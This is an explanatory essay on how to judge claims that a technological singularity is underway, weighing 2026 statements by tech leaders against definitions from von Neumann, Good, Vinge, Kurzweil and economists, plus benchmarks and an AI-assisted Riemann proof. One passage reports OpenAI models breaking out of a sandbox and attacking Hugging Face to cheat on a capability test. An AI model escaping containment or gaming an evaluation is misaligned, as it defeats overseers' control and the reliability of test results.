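# How to judge whether a technological singularity is underway or has already happened

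## What is claimed, and what "singularity" means

The technological singularity is a proposed turning point in history after which human affairs would change in ways that no one could predict from earlier experience. Most writers connect it with machines more intelligent than people. The idea dates from the 1950s. For most of the time since, it appeared mainly in science fiction and a small literature on the future of computing, and the event was always expected some decades later. In 2026 the heads of several large technology companies said that the singularity had arrived or was close. Many researchers disagreed, partly over what AI systems can do and partly over the meaning of "singularity", which has at least six definitions.

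### The announcements of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI research division, Google DeepMind, made the mildest version of the claim. In May he closed the product announcements at Google's developer conference by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later, in an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, he said the word "means the era that we're in". As evidence he cited the year's progress in agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), which were starting to work, in coding, which was starting to work properly, and in parts of science and mathematics, which were speeding up. According to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, he also said at the conference that he expected very fast incremental improvement, rather than a particular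 day on which the world would wake up to a superintelligence.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in a podcast interview released on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment" (transcribed in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The interviewer had asked what drives the heads of technology companies, according to The Indian Express in *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Altman supported his remark by recalling that ten years earlier, he and his colleagues had treated the subject as lunch-table talk. He added that AI had advanced exponentially, with no single identifiable tipping point. The press accounts don't mention him citing any measurement. He had made a similar claim in a June 2025 blog post.

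Journalists linked the remark to an event of the same month. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to cheat on a test of their abilities. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, did make the link when he wrote "We are in the Singularity" on the social network X, in reply to a post about recent advances that included the attack. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, his evidence was that AI systems had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. But Musk had made similar statements before those events. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, points in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* to examples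 from January 2026, from the year before and from as far back as 2017.

Musk made his strongest statement in November. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A day later, Musk called the proof one more feat "achieved by super intelligence" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). On the 22nd he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*). He was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis and, as El Cronista (2026) observed, named no model and gave no evidence. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that no car can yet drive itself everywhere (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical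 Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, published an essay on the same day as Musk's post and drew a more careful conclusion from the same proof, a forecast whose reasoning others can examine. He argued that AI research takes less intellect than proving the Riemann hypothesis did, so AI systems should soon be able to automate it and improve themselves.

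*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026), a newsletter essay of 28 November, made a similar claim based on six days of results: the Riemann announcement, two rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory, a proposal in quantum gravity and the naming of the likely artist behind an anonymous sketchbook of 1808. Most of these results were a few days old and rested on the word of the people who had announced them. At an Amazon conference on 1 December, Altman spoke instead of a "new renaissance" and predicted another year of acceleration. Business Standard's account of the talk, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), does not contain the word "singularity".

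Marcus complains that neither Altman nor Musk has said what he means by the word, and reporters have given it different meanings. Quiroz-Gutierrez explained Altman's singularity as the point at which AI surpasses humans. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), explained the same remark as a claim that AI can now improve itself. Live Science described the singularity as the threshold beyond which people cannot predict the technology's advance. Kahn (2026), in the magazine feature *Welcome to the singularity*, described it as a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. Any of these could be true while the others were false. A program might improve its own code and still be worse than people at most things, and people have often failed to predict technologies that were not intelligent. Hassabis did give a definition, "the era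 that we're in," but it sets no condition that the era could fail to meet.

### Six definitions

The oldest recorded use of the term is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever-faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The remark doesn't mention intelligent machines, and von Neumann apparently had ordinary technical progress in mind.

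In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good described how machines could cause an "intelligence explosion", though he did not call it a singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built before the year 2000. Because his definition covers all intellectual activities, a machine that beats every mathematician at mathematics but does nothing else well does not meet it.

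The modern use of the term begins with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) defined the event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress would run much faster and "our old models must be discarded". He allowed for several routes: a computer, a large network together with its users, a person working through a very close computer interface, or a biologically enhanced human. Vinge distinguished his view from von Neumann's by treating superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. On his definition, then, rapid technological progress since 1993 is not enough to show that a singularity has happened. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

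Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, popularized the idea with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with computers around 2045, and he kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. He uses "singularity" to mean a period when technology moves so fast that what follows is hard to imagine, and when people extend their own minds with machines. Accounts of his prediction differ on how sudden the change would be. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes an unmistakable break. Mediafax, in *„Profetul” singularității*, reports Kurzweil's view that the change will not come overnight and that its first steps have already been taken.

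The remaining two definitions depend on the difference between exponential and super-exponential growth, which people often overlook in public discussion. Money in a savings account at a fixed interest rate grows exponentially. It rises by the same percentage every year, so it takes as long to go from one hundred to two hundred as from one million to two million. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage itself keeps rising, as it would if the bank raised the interest rate as the balance grew. Each doubling takes less time than the one before.

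Economists who use the word mean a sharp rise in the growth of output. William Nordhaus, for example, described an economic singularity as a boundary past which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate steeply. Growth might jump from one steady rate to a much higher one, or its rate might keep climbing. An economy might meet this definition with machines that nobody would call intelligent.

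The strictest meaning comes from mathematics, where a finite-time singularity is a definite date at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity. Suppose something doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The doubling times add up to twenty years, so the quantity passes every finite number before year twenty. Shrinking doubling times do not always produce a singularity. If the doublings take ten years, then a half of ten, a third of ten, a quarter of ten and so on, their total grows without limit and there is no such date, although this growth is also faster than exponential. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a model that predicts a singularity must stop describing its subject by the predicted date.

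Simple exponential growth has no special date. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on such a curve, the part ahead looks impossibly steep and the part behind looks flat. The curve would have looked the same from 2016, so Altman's appeal to exponential growth doesn't support his other remark, that this is the moment.

Amnon Eden and three co-authors compared accounts of this kind in the introduction to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection. They found that the careful ones share three components: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Von Neumann's remark doesn't include superintelligence, and the economists' version doesn't require it, so the finding describes a central group of views and not everything that has been called a singularity. The three components are still a useful check on the statements of 2026. In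 November, Musk asserted superintelligence but didn't address the other two. Altman and Hassabis described acceleration. None of them claimed a discontinuity, and Altman came close to denying one when he said that the curve has no single defining moment. A discontinuity can take years and still look abrupt on the scale of centuries, but anyone who says that one has happened should be able to name something that used to be true and no longer is.

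### Criteria and signs

Evidence that a term applies can be a criterion, which is part of what the term means, or a sign, which only makes it more likely that the term applies. Infection with the influenza virus is the criterion for having influenza. Fever is a sign of influenza, but many people with a fever have something else, and some people with influenza have no fever.

Vinge distinguished his criterion for the singularity, superhuman intelligence, from the "symptoms" he expected beforehand. He predicted that automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, that the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true, and that ideas, even radical ones, would spread ever faster. All of these symptoms could be present for decades without any superhuman intelligence existing. He also said that if the singularity were not going to happen, people would see the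 performance of computer hardware begin to level off.

The same fact can be a criterion under one definition and a sign under another. A lasting leap in economic growth would settle the question under an economic definition like Nordhaus's, but under Vinge's it would only be a reason to look for the intelligence behind it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a fairly strong sign under Good's definition if it stands and the machine did the essential part, since few people thought such a proof was near. It does not meet the definition by itself, because mathematics is only one intellectual activity among many.

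A sign of a singularity is weaker evidence the more likely it would have been without one. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the test environment in the Hugging Face attack had not been isolated the way engineers routinely isolate such systems. If he is right, a capable hacking program could have escaped even with no singularity in prospect, so the escape should not change anyone's estimate of whether one is underway by much. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. He said neither had happened, since the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down.

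If people agreed on a criterion for the singularity, they would still disagree about whether the facts meet it. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, August 2026) describes two South African experts who accepted the same test but reached opposite verdicts.

### "Underway" and "has occurred"

The claims also differ in tense. The claim that a singularity is underway is partly a prediction, unlike the claim that one has already happened. Similarly, if someone says an overfilled bath has flooded the floor, anyone can check by looking. But if the water is still below the rim, the claim that a flood is underway depends partly on what happens next. If the bath has an overflow hole that drains water as fast as the tap supplies it, the level will stop rising and the floor will stay dry. The claim would then have been false from the start, even if every measurement of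 the rising water was correct.

To call a process underway is to claim that it will reach its end unless something from outside stops it. If a bath is about to flood and somebody turns off the tap, a flood was underway and that person prevented it. If the bath's overflow hole would have drained the excess water anyway, no flood was underway. For AI, a government ban would be an outside intervention, like turning off the tap. Vinge described a limit within the process, like the overflow hole, in 1993. He wrote that if people proved unable to automate the design work that further improvement needs, the world would end up with very powerful hardware, no way to push it further, and no runaway.

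Musk's November statement is a "has occurred" claim, so people can test it against today's systems once they have a definition of superintelligence. Altman's "in the singularity", Bauschard's "entering" and Hassabis's "foothills" depend on what comes next. Even if every benchmark score and proof that their supporters cite is correct, these claims could turn out to have been wrong in 2026 if progress later slows for reasons already present that year. To judge them, people would need to understand the mechanism, which for the bath means knowing whether there is a hole and how wide it is, because more readings of the rising level would not help much.

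How much anyone could settle at the time depends on the definition:

| Definition | What someone would have to observe | When they could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | Human affairs no longer continuing in any form known before | Only after. Faster technical progress is visible earlier, but it is a sign |
| Good | A machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, followed by better machines of its own design | During. Testers could examine the first machine once it existed, and the explosion only as its successors appeared |
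| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence of any origin driving progress, and old models of the world failing | The intelligence during, the failure of the models only after. His symptoms would come before |
| Kurzweil | People merging with machine intelligence while technology changes too fast to follow | During, over a period of years |
| Economists | Growth of output far above its past range, and staying there | The rise during, after a delay for the statistics. Its persistence only after |
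| Mathematicians | Doubling times that shrink on a schedule adding up to a finite date | Before, and only as a model fitted to data. Nobody could ever observe the infinite value |

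## Superhuman ability and unpredictability as tests

Taken literally, Good's definition rules out any machine that even one living person can keep up with at a single intellectual activity.

Most claims that superintelligence has arrived rest on peak ability, meaning a machine's performance in its best subjects. Good's condition requires breadth, so it depends on performance in the machine's weakest subjects. Yates (2026) used peak ability in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, where he expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Seth used breadth when he told Live Science that a singularity "has got to be good at everything and change everything". He granted that AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs, but thought it weak at common sense and at acting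 in the physical world. Yates and Seth could agree on everything AI can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

But Good's definition is stricter than his argument for an intelligence explosion requires. A program that beat every engineer at designing AI systems could design a better successor even if it wrote bad novels. Superhuman ability in AI design would therefore matter far more than superhuman ability in number theory. This is why Wang argued from the Riemann proof to AI research, where AI systems already do part of the work. His inference could fail if AI research also requires abilities that a proof does not, such as judging which experiments deserve scarce computer time.

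### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, said they had "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof-checking programs, some by outside contributors, then accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

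Computers have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians do not yet fully understand it. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and no one has independently reviewed either in full. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note on the central argument on 2 December. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, accepted in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, that someone had found and formally verified a proof, but it expected the road to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. Its president told the BBC that it has not decided whether to award the prize, according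 to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

So there is little doubt that the theorem is true. It is less clear how much of the ability behind the proof was the machine's. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked on a much simpler problem, and that he steered the work to a setting where they might work again. Claude then did technical work in a branch of mathematics that he says he has not mastered. For example, the argument repeats one construction many times in a chain, and Claude proposed the length of the chain. Alpöge thought this choice alone would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

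No unaided person had managed the proof in 167 years. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that Alessandro Masullo released a rival proof by conventional methods straight after the announcement, but he says it is incomplete. The result is therefore strong evidence that a very good mathematician with Claude can do what no mathematician could do alone. Good's condition is about the machine by itself, so testing it would require giving the same model the same problem without Alpöge, or with a partner who knew much less.

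Vinge's definition allows for a person and a computer working together, but he didn't think every superhuman result from such a pair was enough to meet it. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test, yet he still put the singularity in the future.

### Driving, robots and the ten tasks

LeCun replied to Musk that no car yet drives itself in all conditions ("level 5"), even though the industry has billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, and called the result "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

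NDTV collected objections from other X users. One said that the 17-year-old had really had 17 years of training. That is a fair point about the 20 hours, but it doesn't show that a self-driving car can drive everywhere. Another said that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers. Those cars may well be safer than human drivers on the streets they serve but still be unable to handle a snowed-in mountain road. A third compared LeCun to people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 because it could not count the letters in "strawberry". The comparison is a reason to expect the gap to close, but it doesn't support Musk's claim that superintelligence was already here.

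Musk's defenders could also say that driving is not an intellectual activity, so a machine could meet Good's condition and still be clumsy. This answers the point about robots better than the point about practice hours, because LeCun's comparison is mostly about learning a new skill from little experience, which is hard to leave out of any list of intellectual abilities. Vinge would probably have taken the example seriously too. In notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) named autonomous cars as one of the applications to watch and told AI researchers that any problems they failed to solve would be "revelations in themselves".

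Marcus has tried to define breadth in a way that judges can score. His test is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do anything people can do, including experts. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, drew up ten tasks for such a system. They include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage then bet on the tasks at odds of 10 to 1. Under the rules in Marcus's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, an agreed panel of judges will decide what was technically feasible by the end of 2027 at a modest cost per task, with a million dollars of computing as a rough guide. Ten completely separate systems, one for each task, would not count.

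That last rule matters for Good's condition because he wrote about a single machine. A collection of programs, each the best in the world at one task, might together cover many tasks even if no single program did. The rule is hard to apply in borderline cases because a company can put many specialised programs behind one chat window and sell them as one product.

One reader of the bet thought that the tasks at the level of Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel winners went beyond AGI, because so few people could do them. Passing them would still not meet Good's condition, which requires a machine to far surpass the best people. Ten tasks are also only a sample of all intellectual activities, so passing all ten would show great breadth but would not establish that the system can do the rest. A clear failure at any one of them would show that it does not meet Good's condition.

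### What a benchmark score can refute

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can teach itself a new skill from problems unlike any in its training. People score close to 100%. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the test, released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. By 24 July the best score was 30.2%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, which are the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% on the same day using software features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working material, but the 62.7% is the score to compare with March's.

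Anyone who said in March that this kind of AI could never pick up an unfamiliar task on the spot had been proved wrong by September. One clear success is enough to disprove a claim that something can't be done, but a benchmark can't establish that a machine surpasses everyone at everything, because it tests only a few of an unlimited number of activities. This benchmark also has a low ceiling. If ordinary people get nearly full marks, a machine with full marks has matched them, but the score can't show how far above them it is. Developers may also have prepared their systems for this type of problem, in which case the scores overstate how much general ability has grown.

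A low score, by contrast, can count heavily against superintelligence. Astra did not meet Good's condition in September, because it scored 62.7% on a test that people find easy. Its 99.9% score with extra software weakens that conclusion if the software counts as part of the machine, which people can reasonably dispute. The foundation did not claim that either score showed Astra was AGI.

Claims about what AI cannot do also need careful wording. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) responded to Altman in July that AI cannot yet "learn" on the run or make itself smarter. The ARC scores count against the claim about learning if it means working out an unfamiliar task while attempting it, but not if it means retaining the lesson afterwards, as people do.

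### A formula for the singularity

If no single test is decisive, one might combine several. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues proposed what they called the first metric for how far the singularity has advanced. They chose nine abilities, including creativity, learning, reasoning and the initiative to find interesting problems, and seven milestones in AI. The milestones included the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, the Go program AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, and a program's proof of an open conjecture in algebra in 1996. Each ability started at a probability of 50%, and each relevant milestone raised that probability.

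The tool for raising it was Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability. In terms of odds, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The probability for creativity, for example, rose from 85% before AlphaGo's victory (odds of about 5.7 to 1) to 97% afterwards (about 32 to 1). Lara and colleagues therefore treated the victory as about 5.7 times as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. They published no separate estimate of how likely the victory was if the hypothesis was false. Their figures fit a rule that sets this chance at 100% minus the chance if the hypothesis was true, here 15% against 85%, but the two need not add up to 100%. Someone might think AlphaGo's victory was 85% likely if general machine intelligence is on its way and 80% likely if it isn't, since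 Go is a game with fixed rules. The odds would then hardly change. Lara and colleagues themselves state that evidence adds almost nothing when people would have expected it anyway.

The final figure, 83%, is the average of the nine probabilities. Six of them were above 92%, while initiative and the ability to overcome apparent contradictions stayed at 50% because no milestone was relevant to them. An average lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, but under Good's condition they cannot. If a singularity requires all nine abilities and they are independent, the probabilities should be multiplied, which gives about 14%.

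Lara and colleagues also leave the hypothesis unclear. They set out to measure the present state of the singularity, but conclude that general machine intelligence will arrive with a probability of 83%, without saying when. They give no score at which a singularity would have begun. They also entered only successes, so adding more milestones of the same kind can only raise the figure. For example, the Riemann proof would raise it, but the lack of a level-5 car has no effect.

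### Does a singularity need autonomous machines?

Jackson replied after the Hugging Face attack that a singularity would also need AI with self-chosen goals and the means to sustain itself. Good's definition includes neither requirement. Good called his machine the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it, so a docile machine that worked only on the problems people gave it could be ultraintelligent. Vinge expected ultraintelligent machines to stop being anyone's tools, but as a consequence of their intelligence rather than a separate requirement. He also thought they might always depend on living things in some ways.

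Jackson's point is stronger against people who took the break-in as a sign of machine independence. Critics of that reading offered more ordinary explanations. Crowcroft called the attack "a very tedious pile of script kiddie automation" (a script kiddie is an unskilled hacker who runs other people's programs). Marcus said OpenAI's usual safety filters would have prevented it.

### Vinge's symptoms and his schedule

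Vinge's second idea was that prediction fails at the singularity. In a 1995 interview, now in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Vinge (2005) made a weaker claim at a conference, saying that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". In both versions, the reason is that people cannot foresee what a superhuman intelligence will do, just as other animals could not foresee what humans would do.

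Prediction fails after the singularity, so Vinge also looked for earlier signs. In 1993, besides automation and unemployment, he expected truly productive work to fall to a smaller and smaller elite. He also expected other creative people to find, as science-fiction writers had, that they could no longer imagine a future more than a few decades away. In the 2005 talk he listed signs that no singularity was coming, such as the failure of large software projects.

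*Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008) also describes a "hard takeoff". In the passage that Gizmodo quoted, one of the researchers' experiments finally works and transforms the world within hours. Vinge thought this possible partly because malicious software can already spread very fast. In 2005 he had said that a hard takeoff might have no obvious precursors, so the symptoms are useful only if the change is gradual, and their absence is no reassurance against a hard takeoff.

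| What Vinge said to look for | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automation of higher- and higher-level jobs (1993) | Seen in part. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis is an example, but Vinge gave no scale for the level of a job |
| True technological unemployment (1993) | Checkable from employment figures. Not seen on a large scale |
| Productive work confined to a shrinking elite (1993) | Too vague. It depends on which work counts as truly productive |
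| Radical ideas quickly becoming commonplace (1993) | Too vague to measure, although Altman's memory of the singularity as lunch-table talk fits it |
| Creative people unable to imagine what comes next (1993) | Too vague. Vinge had already heard it from comic-book writers in 1993 |
| Against a singularity: computer hardware levelling off in the early 2000s (1993) | Checkable, and it did not happen. In 2010 Vinge judged hardware still on track |
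| Against a singularity: large software projects failing (2005) | Too vague. Some always fail, and he gave no rate |
| A world transformed within hours (2008) | Clear enough to check. Not seen |

In 2010 Vinge reported that friends were asking him, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" He had predicted that the singularity would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He answered that he still thought it the most likely outcome for the near future, short of a catastrophe, and kept the same dates. The window had twenty years left, so almost nothing could have put him behind schedule. It will become a real test at the end of 2030. Even then, a miss would not refute him outright, because he said only that it would surprise him and never gave the dates a probability.

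### Forecasters' errors as a measure

Unpredictability might be easier to measure through forecasts with dates and numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, found in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating AI progress, judging by recent benchmark results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came sooner than some people expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected it to remain unproved until 2035. A month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050.

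Other forecasts overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of old forecasts, includes one that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI o-series model solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did. Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which the review grades "mostly false".

Errors like these don't by themselves show that prediction has failed. If experts regularly underestimate benchmark progress, they can correct for this by raising their forecasts. It would be better evidence if errors in forecasts made equally far ahead kept growing from year to year even after that correction. A single survey or a handful of famous misses cannot show this.

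The failed predictions were also about dates. Mathematicians knew for more than a century what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be, and Tao had even described the kind of partnership that found it. Vinge meant a more severe kind of unpredictability, in which people could not describe the future in advance at all. Marcus considered this meaning of "singularity" in his reply to Altman and Musk, and said that we are not there yet.

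Even if the errors did grow, they might not be a sign of superhuman intelligence. Wars and financial markets are very hard to predict, and nobody attributes this to superhuman intelligence. Share prices are hard to forecast because ordinary traders act on any forecast that looks reliable, which moves the price before the forecast comes true. A run of surprises in AI could have similarly ordinary causes, such as companies keeping their best models secret until they announce a result.

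Defenders of Vinge can answer that someone who fails to predict next month's share prices still knows that there will be companies, shares and prices, and that at a singularity this background knowledge would fail too. This distinguishes a singularity from a stock market crash, but it also means that forecasting scores can't test for a singularity, because they measure errors on questions that people already know how to ask.

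Superhuman ability can even make some things easier to predict. A chess player facing a much stronger program can be almost certain of losing, but cannot reliably predict the program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program.

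## The argument that phones and social media were the beginning

In some accounts, the singularity begins without a superhuman machine. In his December 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that the change had begun a few years earlier, with smartphones, social media and search engines. He called it "the merge", meaning a joining of people and machines, and suggested that people had stopped saying "singularity" partly because the word implies a single moment. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, traces the claim to a 2016 interview in which Altman said that the merge had begun.

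Altman did not set out his argument formally, but it has four premises:

1. Phones, feeds and search engines already steer people. In Altman's words, phones "control us", social media feeds "determine how we feel" and search engines "decide what we think".
2. People and algorithms improve each other. The algorithms change people, people improve the algorithms, and AI works out how to build better chips for itself.
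3. This process is continuous with the arrival of superhuman AI. The algorithms behind the feeds are an early form of what will later surpass us.
4. Gradual processes are hard to notice, so the lack of a visible break is no objection.

His evidence for the first premise was mostly his own experience. He had been "extremely addicted to the internet" until he made an effort to stop, and he could "still wistfully remember" having an attention span. He added that no single person understood the algorithms anymore, though they still served the goals their makers had set.

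### Support from Vinge and from the philosophy of mind

Vinge had described a similar route, which he called Intelligence Amplification, in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone, because it builds on minds that already work. He wrote that it was happening naturally, that its developers mostly did not recognise it for what it was, and that each improvement in people's access to information was "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. One research project he recommended was an interface that would let people use computers and networks without sitting in one spot, which is a fair description of a smartphone. He also thought the internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did. The notes for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* still listed Intelligence Amplification,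 as the radical endpoint of research on how people and computers work together.

Vinge would have agreed that a phone could be a step towards the singularity, and that the people who built it might not know it was one. But for him the singularity itself still required superhuman intelligence, and a phone owner who can look up any fact is not obviously more intelligent than every person who ever lived.

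Philosophers have gone further and argued that a device can be part of its owner's mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape in their heads but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen, including the time to choose the button, and they often rotate it on the screen just to see whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count outside.

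They then extended the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in a notebook that he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened it. They named four features that make the case a clear one, though they were less sure that the last was necessary. The things on a phone have these features to very different degrees:

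| Feature of Otto's notebook | A phone's contacts list | A search engine | A social media feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes | True of many people | No. People mostly scroll without a question in mind |
| The information is easy to get at | Yes | Yes, with a connection | Only what the ranking algorithm selects |
| He accepts what he finds automatically | Yes | Often | Sometimes. People also argue with what they read there |
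| He consciously accepted the information earlier | Yes, when he saved the number | Usually not | Usually not |

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their criteria for being part of a person's mind, unless that person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many smartphone owners now fit that description. "The Extended Mind" therefore supports Altman's view of the contacts list and, to a lesser extent, of the search engine.

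Clark and Chalmers's argument gives Altman very little support on the feed, where he sees the strongest control over people's emotions. They were willing to leave experiences inside the head, so their argument doesn't cover how people feel. Otto's notebook also serves his purposes, while Altman described feeds that work against their users' purposes, which sounds more like an outside influence than a part of oneself. A defender could reply that a craving for cigarettes also works against a person's purposes and is certainly in the mind. But the craving is in the mind because it arises in the brain. The feed doesn't arise there, so it would have to qualify by doing the job of a memory or a belief.

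### Do feeds determine how people feel?

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the largest direct test, in which researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for one week in January 2012. One group saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Two control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then used software to count the emotional words in the users' own posts.

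Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The larger effects were 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically vary). A difference of that size in men's average height would be one or two millimetres.

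The participants did not know they were in an experiment. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, worried that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. The secrecy does have one scientific advantage, since participants' expectations cannot explain the result. Chance is also an unlikely explanation with so many people. The feed did have an effect, though a tiny one.

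The effect could be larger over years than over a week. Counting words is also a crude way to measure feelings, because someone may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different, or feel worse without writing about it.

Emotions also spread on social media for reasons that have little to do with the ranking algorithm. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rain as a natural experiment on millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional content of people's status messages and those of their friends in other cities where it was dry. For each person it affected directly, rain altered the emotional expression of one or two others. This indirect effect is substantial, but the moods spread between friends, as they presumably also did through letters and telephone calls.

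A trial of phones themselves found much larger effects. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. One randomly chosen group started immediately, and the other served as a comparison for two weeks before starting its own block. In the first group, average daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161.

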